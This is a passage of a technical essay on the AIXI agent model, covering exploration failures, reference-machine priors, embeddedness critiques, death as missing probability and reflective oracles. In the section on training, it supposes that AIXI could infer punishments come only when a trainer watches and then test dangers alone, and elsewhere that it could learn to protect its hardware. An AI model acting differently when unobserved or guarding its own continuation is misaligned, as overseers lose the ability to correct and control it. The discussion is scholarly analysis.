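A better reference machine might exclude dogmatic priors, but AIXI would still eventually stop exploring, as Laurent Orseau proved in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts how this refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. Orseau's theorem covers every Bayesian agent that gives some weight to all computable environments, so it holds for every reference machine.

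The argument goes roughly as follows. In a certain world, one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. The other leads into a corridor without rewards, which takes up nearly all of the agent's horizon before it returns to the start. If AIXI kept entering the corridor forever, the reward it expected on those visits would approach zero, as in the proof that AIXI is incomputable. But the expected reward for staying out would always be at least half the weight that AIXI gives to the true world. AIXI must therefore eventually prefer to stay out, so it enters the corridor only a finite number of times.

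A second world could be identical until AIXI tries the neglected action for the last time, after which that action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI can't tell the two worlds apart, so it keeps receiving 1/2 per cycle and misses half of the available reward forever. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect, since the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and further tests aren't worth the expected loss of reward.

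Agents that explore more can avoid this. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over a whole horizon, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that the expected shortfall of such an agent shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling as a way to repair AIXI, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists several other methods, including bursts of exploration and built-in optimism.

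The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike's thesis describes a row of levers in which the first always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 unknown levers, 100 cycles to go and a first lever that gives 0.99, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time and gets a total of 1 less than an agent that knew the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

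Exploration can also be fatal. An agent that has to find every hidden source of reward must eventually try every action, including those it can't undo. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent in an inescapable "hell" still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do any better from there. The thesis proves a more useful result for worlds where mistakes become easy to repair: Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle goes to zero under suitable discounting.

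How far the agent looks ahead also matters. Lattimore and Hutter proved that weak asymptotic optimality is possible when the agent discounts future rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but only for an incomputable agent. They showed that it is impossible when the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, because a single thorough exploration would use up a fixed share of its life so far. Hutter had compared this kind of horizon to the way people plan. These impossibility results apply to agents that don't choose at random.

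AIXI's failure to explore is a less serious flaw than it first seems, because no known agent both explores enough to find every opportunity and avoids every trap. AIXI makes the trade-off that is best according to its own prior. This strengthens the case that the prior matters, since AIXI may keep any errors the prior contains.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff's method don't work together. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine, defenders reply that all such priors converge, with probability one, as data accumulate. When critics object that the prior is incomputable, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. So even for pure prediction, the reassurance offered by the invariance theorem may not apply to anything a computer can run.

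The priors converge because each gives some probability to everything that the others do. Computable approximations lack this property. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Neth then applies a theorem by the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that a prior that gives some probability to something another prior excludes must also give some probability to the two polarising. Priors polarise when the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement.

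MC-AIXI-CTW can't learn that rewards arrive in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An AIXI approximation that included the short program for this pattern would learn it easily. The two could keep making different predictions about when the next reward will arrive, no matter how many of the same rewards they had observed.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences would restore convergence. But choosing those sequences would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. A reviewer suggested to Neth that an agent's real beliefs might follow the incomputable prior, and that the approximations might only be tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such beliefs, since it can represent and act on only a computable prior.

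Neth's argument shows that approximations need not converge, though the ones people build may agree closely on ordinary data. An engineer therefore can't dismiss the choice of machine or approximation method by appealing to a theorem about the incomputable ideal.

### The case for more built-in knowledge

If every learner must start with some assumptions, perhaps they should suit the world we live in. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure based on this idea, which he called pragmatic general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it averages an agent's success over many environments, but it replaces the universal prior with weights for the environments and goals that matter in a particular setting. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses.

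Goertzel's measure and Legg and Hutter's both depend on a choice of weights. The bad-prior results show that this choice is implicit in Legg and Hutter's reference machine. Goertzel's measure looks less objective because someone has to choose the weights explicitly, but that also lets people see the choice and argue about it.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly in 2019 that there is no intelligence in general, only intelligence over some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is specialised for the problems humans face. Like Wang, he objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a designer can build skill in. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills. For a fair comparison with people, he would give a machine roughly what developmental psychologists think infants start with: a basic grasp of objects,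 agents with goals, number and simple geometry.

These arguments bear more on AIXI as a model of human-like intelligence than on AIXI as a predictor. By the invariance theorem, a predictor that starts without knowledge of objects loses at most the number of bits it takes to describe them, but an agent's losses have no such limit. A robot that doesn't know what a cliff is may learn only by falling off one, when it can no longer use the knowledge. An infant born with some sense of depth has an advantage that later learning can't replace.

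The slow learning of MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI, does not show how much built-in knowledge AIXI itself would need, because AIXI could discover a short program for the rules of noughts and crosses and use it straight away.

### Choosing a natural machine, or supplying data first

Defenders of AIXI accept that the reference machine encodes some knowledge, and many find this unsurprising because any language makes some ideas easier to express than others. One reply is to look for a natural machine. Genewein and colleagues treat the choice of machine as a softer way to favour relevant environments, because it changes their weights without excluding any computable environment.

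Nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to derive one from how likely each universal machine is to simulate each other one when it runs random programs. He looked for a stable set of weights that would single out the natural machines, but proved that none exists. Another idea is to require short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter note, someone then has to choose the standard. The requirement also wouldn't rule out all dogmatic machines, because a machine with a dogma as simple as "do nothing" takes little more to describe than the standard machine itself.

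The other reply is to give the agent a large body of data before it acts. AIXI fails to correct its errors because it never tries the actions that would reveal them, but someone else can try them and show it the record. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from the history of a policy that explores enough, even if the agent would never have explored that much. In the dogmatic example, one record of an agent that disobeyed and still received a reward would rule out the punishing environment. For the two doors, a record of someone else going through one of them would be enough if AIXI's prior treats that person's experience as relevant to its own.

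Data can't remove every bad prior, though. Suppose the punishing environment starts to punish disobedience only after a billion cycles. The first billion cycles of data would fit this environment perfectly, and a machine that gave it enough weight would make AIXI just as dogmatic from then on. Orseau's result also still holds, because the world may change after the last recorded test. The data therefore have to be combined with a reasonable machine, on which a sudden change of rules at an arbitrary moment takes many extra bits to describe.

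I expect most of the practical difference between ordinary reference machines to disappear with enough varied data, but no theorem establishes this for agents. A proof would need to define ordinary machines without relying on a machine chosen beforehand, and to limit how much reward AIXI could lose with any of them in worlds where mistakes are repairable. Researchers could also gather evidence by training networks on random programs from several languages, giving them all the same records of other agents' behaviour, and then letting them act. If their choices soon agreed, the reference machine would matter little for such approximations. If they kept acting differently, and some kept missing rewards that others found, designers would have to treat the choice of language as part of the agent's knowledge.

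## An agent outside the world it acts on

Even with better starting knowledge, AIXI would still be outside the world that knowledge describes. Critics object that AIXI has no body and that it is not part of its world, two complaints that are easy to confuse. An embodied agent has sensors and limbs. We model an embedded agent as part of the world it predicts and acts on, so events in that world can damage it or change how it thinks.

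For example, the operator of a bomb-disposal robot has a kind of body at the scene through the robot's cameras and arms, but an explosion there would destroy the robot without harming the operator.

AIXI can have a body in the sense that its actions can drive motors and its percepts can come from cameras. Hutter imagined it controlling a humanoid robot. But even if the computer running AIXI sat inside the robot's chest, AIXI would reason as if it were operating the robot from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. AIXI adapts its actions to what it sees, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

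AIXI plans as if it will still be there to choose the best action after anything it might observe. This assumption comes from its formula, which alternates sums over percepts with maxima over actions. Each possible percept, even an image of AIXI's own processor in pieces, is followed by another maximum over actions.

AIXI is also missing from its own hypothesis class because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, its choices are harder to compute than any environment in the class. Some of those environments contain close imitations of AIXI, but none contains an exact copy. This is harmless while AIXI is outside the world, because it takes its actions as given and doesn't need to predict them, but it can cause problems once a physical machine acts in AIXI's place.

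### The anvil

Suppose engineers somehow have a computer powerful enough to run AIXI. They put the computer in a robot and reward the robot for making discoveries. As an experiment, the robot lets an anvil fall on its own head.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argued that AIXI has no good way to foresee the result. The piece is a dialogue between a critic, who also speaks for Yudkowsky, and a fictional defender. According to the critic, an AIXI that had only ever seen a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it after the anvil landed. If it had noticed dirt on its camera lens, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

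One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts replied that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death. An environment that shows nothing but black forever, with the lowest possible reward, is computable, so AIXI already considers it. AIXI might drop the anvil before it had learned enough, but any learner might do the same. One reader of the dialogue remarked that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his children if their parents hadn't kept watch.

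Bensinger's critic argues that AIXI would always consider the darkness far-fetched. AIXI's past is a complicated mixture of good and bad experiences in which every run of zeros eventually ended. A program that reproduces this past and then outputs zeros forever needs an extra rule, so it is longer than one that just carries on. The critic compares AIXI's situation to a morning of implausible accidents with a toaster, after which few people would conclude that their next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

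A difference of a few bits in program length could decide whether AIXI drops the anvil. Suppose that dropping it would raise AIXI's future reward by 1 per cent if the laboratory stayed visible, and reduce that reward to zero if the world went dark. AIXI would drop the anvil only if it thought the odds against darkness were better than 100 to 1. For that, the program that predicts darkness would have to be at least seven bits longer than the one that predicts a visible laboratory.

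A program that correctly predicts a black picture after an anvil crushes the camera might well be shorter than one that predicts a continued view of the laboratory. One such program simulates the laboratory's physics and outputs whatever the simulated camera sends. This accounts for the picture going dark when something covers the lens and flickering when a cable is loose. The program needs no extra rule to make the picture go black when the simulated anvil crushes the camera, but it would need more bits to keep showing the laboratory. Once AIXI has learned this much physics, simplicity favours the correct prediction about the camera.

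The processor is a harder case because, in the same program, AIXI's choices enter from outside, for instance at the wires that lead to the motors. If the anvil destroyed only the processor, the simulated robot would go on moving as AIXI chose, while the real robot would stop. AIXI could know everything about the processor's circuits and still make this mistake, because the program doesn't use the processor to produce the choices.

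Experience could correct AIXI's prediction without correcting the view of the world behind it. The specialist gave the example of an environment that changes after cycle 718, so that one action has the effect of another. This environment is still computable, so AIXI can learn it. AIXI can also learn that its actions stop having any effect when a certain chip breaks. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests letting it practice with mild damage, such as slowing its right arm by putting a magnet on a fuse.

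A reader proposed a similar test, in which AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. These losses would give it good evidence that losing the last machine would leave it unable to see or act at all, and therefore a good reason to protect that machine.

AIXI may therefore learn to avoid anvils while regarding its processor as a valuable tool rather than as itself. Bensinger told one reader that his own criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrives at a conception of death. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself, or that it would learn in time not to.

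### Teaching AIXI to fear what it cannot understand

Bensinger's defender also suggests that a human trainer could lower the reward whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil or walks towards a cliff. AIXI generalises well, so after training on eight kinds of danger it should recognise a ninth.

The critic sees three problems with this:

- AIXI learns to predict what its trainers consider dangerous. If a danger is so unusual that AIXI expects the trainers to miss it, AIXI has no reason to avoid it.
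- The punishments near the cliff are small and temporary. AIXI may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom, and the training has given it no experience of losing all future reward.
- AIXI may notice that each punishment follows a movement of the trainer's hand towards a button. It can then infer that the cliff is harmless when nobody is watching, and test this by approaching the edge alone.

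A much larger punishment would deal with the second problem, but it might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever receive, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did. The defender also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death. Someone would then have to list in advance every picture a camera might show just before a fatal accident.

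These are serious problems for engineers, but some of them apply to people as well. People born without a sense of pain often injure themselves badly. Some walk on damaged feet until the wounds turn septic, although they know as well as anyone that they have bodies. Knowing that they are part of the world evidently isn't enough to keep people safe. Much of their protection comes from pain, a crude signal that starts before the damage becomes serious. The critic's better argument concerns dangers that nobody foresaw. A person who sees a colleague collapse after touching a strange device can infer that it would do the same to him, because he is built like her.

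Bensinger's critic denies that AIXI could make this inference even by watching an identical machine, because destroying the twin wouldn't interrupt AIXI's own percepts and would only give it one more observation. A reader objected that AIXI could compare the two machines in mirrors and read the twin's data through a cable. The shortest program that produced both streams of data might then use the same physics for both, and so predict that an anvil would ruin AIXI's stream too. The shared physics would describe AIXI's cameras and motors but not its choices, which would still enter AIXI's half of the program from outside.

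### Damage to memory

A blow that damages a robot's memory is a bigger problem for AIXI's theory than one that destroys the robot, because AIXI's formula bases every future choice on the complete history. A physical machine has to store that history, and the storage can fail.

Suppose a robot has learned the code to a room in which it receives a reward of 1 per cycle. A button outside gives it a reward of 5 at once but also erases its memory, and finding the code again takes 100 cycles without reward. If the robot plans with AIXI's formula, it expects to remember the code, so it presses the button for an extra 5 and loses 100 while it finds the code again. It has also lost the record of what the button did, so it then presses the button again.

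The specialist's reply about altered actions only partly helps. AIXI could treat the loss of memory as a motor fault, in which it "chooses" the correct digits but sees the arm press the wrong ones. To learn this, it needs a record of the fault, but the button erases that record. Trainers could punish the robot for approaching the button if they knew about it.

Exact AIXI never makes this mistake, because by definition it always has its complete history. The problem arises for machines that approximate AIXI, and a faster processor wouldn't solve it, because a more accurate approximation of the formula would only assume more consistently that it forgets nothing.

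Defenders of AIXI point out that approximations have an advantage over the ideal because they make errors they can later notice. With more computing time, such an agent can work out what it should have done in an earlier cycle and compare this with what the robot's arm did. If the two differ mainly when the processor is hot or damaged, the agent can learn that heat and damage cause its body to act wrongly. It might then conclude that a certain computer in the room usually picks actions that raise its reward, and protect that computer as it would a useful ally. This could plausibly lead to sensible behaviour, but only if the errors are mild enough for the agent to survive and remember them.

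Upgrades raise the same difficulty. Exact AIXI needs no better processor, and the specialist saw nothing to stop it from improving the rest of the robot, for example by adding an arm. An approximation would benefit from more memory or a faster chip. But if it plans with AIXI's formula, it assumes that all its later choices will be the best ones, so it can't see how an upgrade would improve them. It might still install one if its trainers rewarded it. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that the agent would then learn which upgrades please people rather than which ones work.

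### Two games that AIXI*tl* loses

The MIRI critics expressed the complaint about self-modification as a game that anyone can run. The game is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where a robot's program is part of the world, so other robots can read it.

In the game, a robot and a trader stand on neighbouring squares for five steps. The robot carries goods worth $1 and the trader carries goods worth $100. The robot's score is the value of the goods that robots hold on its home square at the end. The trader will swap only if it can be sure that the robot will keep its side of the bargain. The trader can't predict what a huge program will do, so it looks at the first eight slots of the robot's memory and swaps only if they hold a particular short program that will drop the robot's goods and do nothing else in that step.

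To win, the robot has to do the following:

1. Move to the trader's square.
2. Arrange its memory so that the trader finds the required program there.
3. Drop its own goods while the trader drops the $100 goods.
4. Regain control and pick up the $100 goods.
5. Return home.

A short program written for the game does all this and scores $100, but AIXI*tl*, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, can't. When it runs on the robot, it controls only the memory slot that holds commands such as "move" or "drop". The other slots hold AIXI*tl* itself. It can order the robot to drop the goods, but it can't make its own memory look the way the trader demands. It fails no matter how large it is or how many times it replays the game.

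The result can't apply directly to exact AIXI, which has no source code for a trader to read. It also depends on how the engineers connect AIXI*tl* to the robot. They could instead let each of its actions be a complete program for the robot. An outer system would save a copy of AIXI*tl*, let the new program take over the memory for a few steps, and restore the copy. AIXI*tl* would just be choosing very long actions, and it could learn to write the program that the trader wants to see.

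This fix works unless the trader also objects to the backup copy. But it requires the engineers to know beforehand that the memory slots will matter, and AIXI's theory doesn't specify which parts of a machine count as its actions. The engineers could also let AIXI*tl* rewrite its own program directly. After the first change, though, the robot might no longer be running AIXI*tl*, in which case Hutter's theorems would not apply to what it did next.

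In a second game, which needs no mind-reading, a robot and its partner each get 2 if both cooperate. If the robot exploits a cooperative partner, the robot gets 3 and the partner 0. If the partner refuses to cooperate, both get 1. The robot must run a long calculation to find out how to exploit its partner, but this heats its processor, and a wary partner refuses as soon as it detects the heat. A sensible robot would avoid the long calculation and get 2. AIXI*tl* runs all its programs in every cycle and can't skip any, so its processor always heats up and it gets 1.

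The first game is far-fetched, as defenders of AIXI say both are, but the second resembles ordinary situations, such as a robot draining its battery by thinking or having to decide before a falling object lands. In all of these cases, the calculation itself affects the world, and AIXI*tl* has no action for calculating less. This argument doesn't apply to exact AIXI, whose definition involves no physical calculation, but it applies to any computable agent that fixes its amount of thinking in advance.

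### Missing probability as a chance of death

The discussion of the anvil treated death as an endless black picture. AIXI's semimeasures allow for something closer to the real thing, because their probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies in this cycle:

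$$L_\nu(ha) := 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the latest action, and the sum covers every percept $e$ that environment ν could return. If the possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.2. This reading is natural because a policy chooses an action only after a percept arrives, so if no percept arrives, the agent takes no further action.

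Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The designer doesn't have to set that value, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the total.

Adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other rewards change. Death is the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it at once, provided its rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. If its rewards are always negative, it takes an action certain to kill it at once as soon as one is available.

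*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a "perilous" environment in which the agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half their value in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a chance of 1/2 of receiving the first reward, 1/4 of receiving the second, and 1/8 of receiving the third. Its expected total is

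$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23$$

so the safe policy is better. The table compares this with two variations.

| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Every reward lowered by 3, to −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | risky |
| Original rewards, probabilities rescaled to add up to one | 1 | 2 | risky |

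In the second row, the agent prefers action 2 partly because that action is likely to end the environment soon. In the third, rescaling has removed the chance of death from the agent's beliefs, and action 2 simply looks twice as good. Rescaling can therefore determine whether an agent takes a deadly risk, yet most definitions of AIXI include or omit it without comment.

Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would switch itself off once it became capable enough to do so, without anyone having to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They conceded that a suicidal machine is also dangerous, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be difficult.

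### Why survival makes AIXI confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to use experience to estimate its risk of death, but that experience never includes dying. Suppose each cycle carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and AIXI also considers a safe environment that is identical except that the agent never dies in it. If AIXI starts out thinking the two equally likely, each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. Those odds fall to about 1 to 10 after 22 cycles and about 1 to 100 after 44, although the actual risk in each cycle is still 10 per cent.

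Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk is. They describe the agent's own death as an event "from which the agent can never learn".

The agent's reasoning is sound given its evidence. Only about one agent in a hundred would survive 44 cycles at that risk, and a person who had survived 44 rounds of Russian roulette would have good reason to suspect that the gun was empty. But the rare agents that survive by luck will all draw the wrong conclusion. People reduce this error by looking at what happened to others, which AIXI can do only if it has come to see other machines as relevant to its own case.

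AIXI doesn't become reckless about everything. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, its experience fits a deadly cliff and a harmless one equally well, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. It may even become certain that it will live forever while still believing that some actions would kill it.

These results correct one version of the anvil argument, the claim that AIXI can't consider its own death. They also support Bensinger's worry about probability, because a long life in which AIXI survives many risks makes it more confident that those kinds of risk are harmless.

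Missing probability may not represent death. A program can stop producing output because the agent has died in the world it describes, or because the program is stuck in an unrelated calculation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports no strong argument that the end of a program's output tends to coincide with the agent's death. It proposes that the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent would then assume the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is 0 forever, so the agent acts just as it would if it expected to die. The two interpretations can lead to different behavior when a designer replaces rewards with a more general measure of value, because the designer must then decide how good or bad it is for the agent's history to stop.

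AIXI does not explore forever, so it has no guarantee of good long-run performance, but this is an advantage where mistakes can be fatal. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying every action, including the fatal ones. The specialist who answered Bensinger called AIXI's lack of this guarantee a blessing, because trainers might be able to keep a less curious agent away from some dangers indefinitely.

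### Whether software can be intelligent by itself

All these arguments rest on the premise that we can judge how intelligent a policy is before considering what happens when a machine carries it out. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett rejects that premise. A program does nothing until some hardware interprets it, and the same string of bits can make one processor play chess and another crash. In his view, claims about superintelligent software therefore have no definite meaning until someone specifies the hardware. He calls the mistake of separating software from hardware computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. He would instead describe the agent as part of its environment from the start, with no separate interpreter between them.

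This claim concerns embodiment as well as embeddedness. It would apply even if AIXI had an excellent robot body, because the body would determine what the policy achieved.

One reply is that AIXI is a mapping from histories to actions, not a program, so a machine that responded differently would not be AIXI. AIXI can also learn differences in wiring. If the command "left" turns one robot left and another right, AIXI will find out within a few moves which robot it has, and the two robots will soon behave equally well.

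But the reply assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the earlier example with two doors, the agent lost all its future reward by taking one wrong step, and a robot with crossed wires would take that step even if AIXI had chosen the right door. Leike and Hutter's theorems on bad reference machines also give Bennett's objection some support. Those theorems concern an abstract machine, not a physical body, so they don't prove that intelligence belongs only to hardware and software together. They do mean that anyone making a claim about how well AIXI would perform has to name the reference machine and, for a robot, say what its commands do.

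## Versions of AIXI that include themselves in the world

AIXI is outside its world because it takes its own actions as given and its hypothesis class contains no exact copy of itself. Several researchers, some at MIRI, have tried to put it inside by changing one or both of these features while keeping as much of Hutter's mathematics as they could.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct change is to let the agent predict its whole history. Each hypothesis then prints an action, a percept, the next action and so on, without receiving any input. Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's predictor, here written $\xi_U$, to the combined sequence and gets the probability of the next percept by division:

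$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a_t$ the latest action and $e_t$ the next percept. The agent then plans as AIXI does, using these probabilities.

The division turns the agent's own actions into evidence. Suppose a robot thinks its battery is equally likely to be full or low. According to its hypotheses, it goes left 90 per cent of the time when the battery is low and 30 per cent of the time when it is full. After going left, joint AIXI puts the odds of a low battery at 3 to 1, even without reading a gauge. AIXI would leave the odds at 1 to 1. Joint AIXI's reasoning is useful if a low battery makes the robot drift left. But the robot might also avoid going left because that would be evidence of a low battery, even though going left doesn't drain it. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It picks the action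 that you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.

Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail to learn, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter considered a very simple environment in which each percept copies the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They adapted a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that an adversary can choose the actions so that joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. The predictor will again give the correct percept a probability clearly below one in later cycles, however long the copying has gone on. Joint AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero, whereas AIXI's probability can never fall below the weight it gives to the copying environment.

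Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves this particular problem. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the rescaled predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. The original predictor's mistake in the copying environment is therefore that it keeps assigning some probability to no percept arriving, not that it expects the wrong percept. If this missing probability represents the chance of death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed, the agent keeps assigning some probability to being about to die.

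Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. In the negative result an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a harmful sequence. Any harmful sequence must be incomputable, but joint AIXI might still produce one, because its choices are presumably incomputable too. The positive result covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, but the agent also needs good predictions about the actions it rejects to choose well. The positive result also gives no limit on how long the learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance. They think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as input.

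### Worlds that contain an equal

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but it still considers only worlds that are easier to compute than itself. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) called this "a pretty fundamental flaw" because agents in the real world have to deal with others as powerful as themselves.

The game of matching pennies shows why the flaw is hard to fix. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power that can read each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, both get stuck in an endless loop. A better method of prediction can't help as long as neither program uses chance. If the first player is going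 to choose heads, the second will predict this and choose tails, but then the first will predict that and choose tails as well. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it can answer questions only about ordinary programs, and the players would now be programs that consult an oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query to find out whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than *p*. That program may itself use the oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return an answer at random.

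That exception removes the paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability that the program outputs 1 is exactly one half, so either answer is allowed.

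In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which side of the coin is worth more. It does this by describing a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{\text{value of heads} - \text{value of tails} + 1}{2}$$

and asking whether this probability is above one half. Suppose the second player chose heads 60 per cent of the time. Heads would be worth 0.6 to the first player and tails 0.4, so the probability would be 0.6 and the oracle would have to answer "heads" every time. The second player would then do best by always choosing tails, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The only consistent solution is for both players to choose heads exactly half the time.

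Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that answers all such questions consistently, and that agents who use it always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Ordinary game theory requires a list of the players in advance. With a reflective oracle, one program can describe the whole world, including the players, who are parts of it like rocks or clouds.

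Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle. A weighted mixture of all these programs is also a program of this kind. A policy that maximises reward under the mixture is one too, because it can compare two actions by asking the oracle just one question. The agent therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class and can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself.

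The oracle also changes how the agent handles ties and missing probability. If two actions have exactly equal value, the oracle picks one, possibly at random, so the agent never has to find out whether they are tied. If a program might never produce output, the oracle distributes the missing probability arbitrarily among the possible outputs, so the total is always one. Reflective AIXI therefore can't represent its own death as missing probability and would have to represent it as something like an endless state without reward.

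Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm works through a list of all possible questions:

1. At stage *k*, it looks for consistent answers to the first *k* questions. It runs each program for at most *k* steps and considers only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so it can check each candidate in finite time.
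2. If it finds a consistent set of answers, it tries to extend that set to the next question with greater precision.
3. If no extension works, it goes back and tries a different set.

Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and because a reflective oracle exists, some line of search never fails. The algorithm therefore returns to any given stage only finitely many times, so its answers converge.

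As a result, some program can approximate reflective AIXI's choices to any accuracy if it runs for long enough. For exact AIXI, Leike and Hutter's best result also requires a halting oracle. Reflective AIXI has this advantage because its oracle's random answers hide enough information to prevent anyone from using the oracle to solve the halting problem. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because it suggests a way to approximate AIXI.

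### What equal players learn about each other

The ability to consider an equal opponent is useful only if the agent can learn what that opponent will do. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same known game, each maximising expected reward according to its own beliefs. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give nonzero probability to what the others actually do.

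This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. Suppose each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is another strategy of the same type, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Adding that response changes both players' beliefs, which changes the best responses again.

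For more than twenty years, researchers knew how to meet the condition only for small sets of strategies, and several theorems suggested that large sets could not meet it. The strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form a large set that meets the condition. This set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set.

One of the impossibility theorems, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, shows how much the oracle contributes. They add a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies. Heads and tails then almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player has no reason to randomise. If neither player randomises, they either fail to predict each other or pass up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Leike and colleagues escape this partly because their set of games is too small to include arbitrary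 random payoffs, and partly because the oracle can make the two values exactly equal by how it assigns the missing probability.

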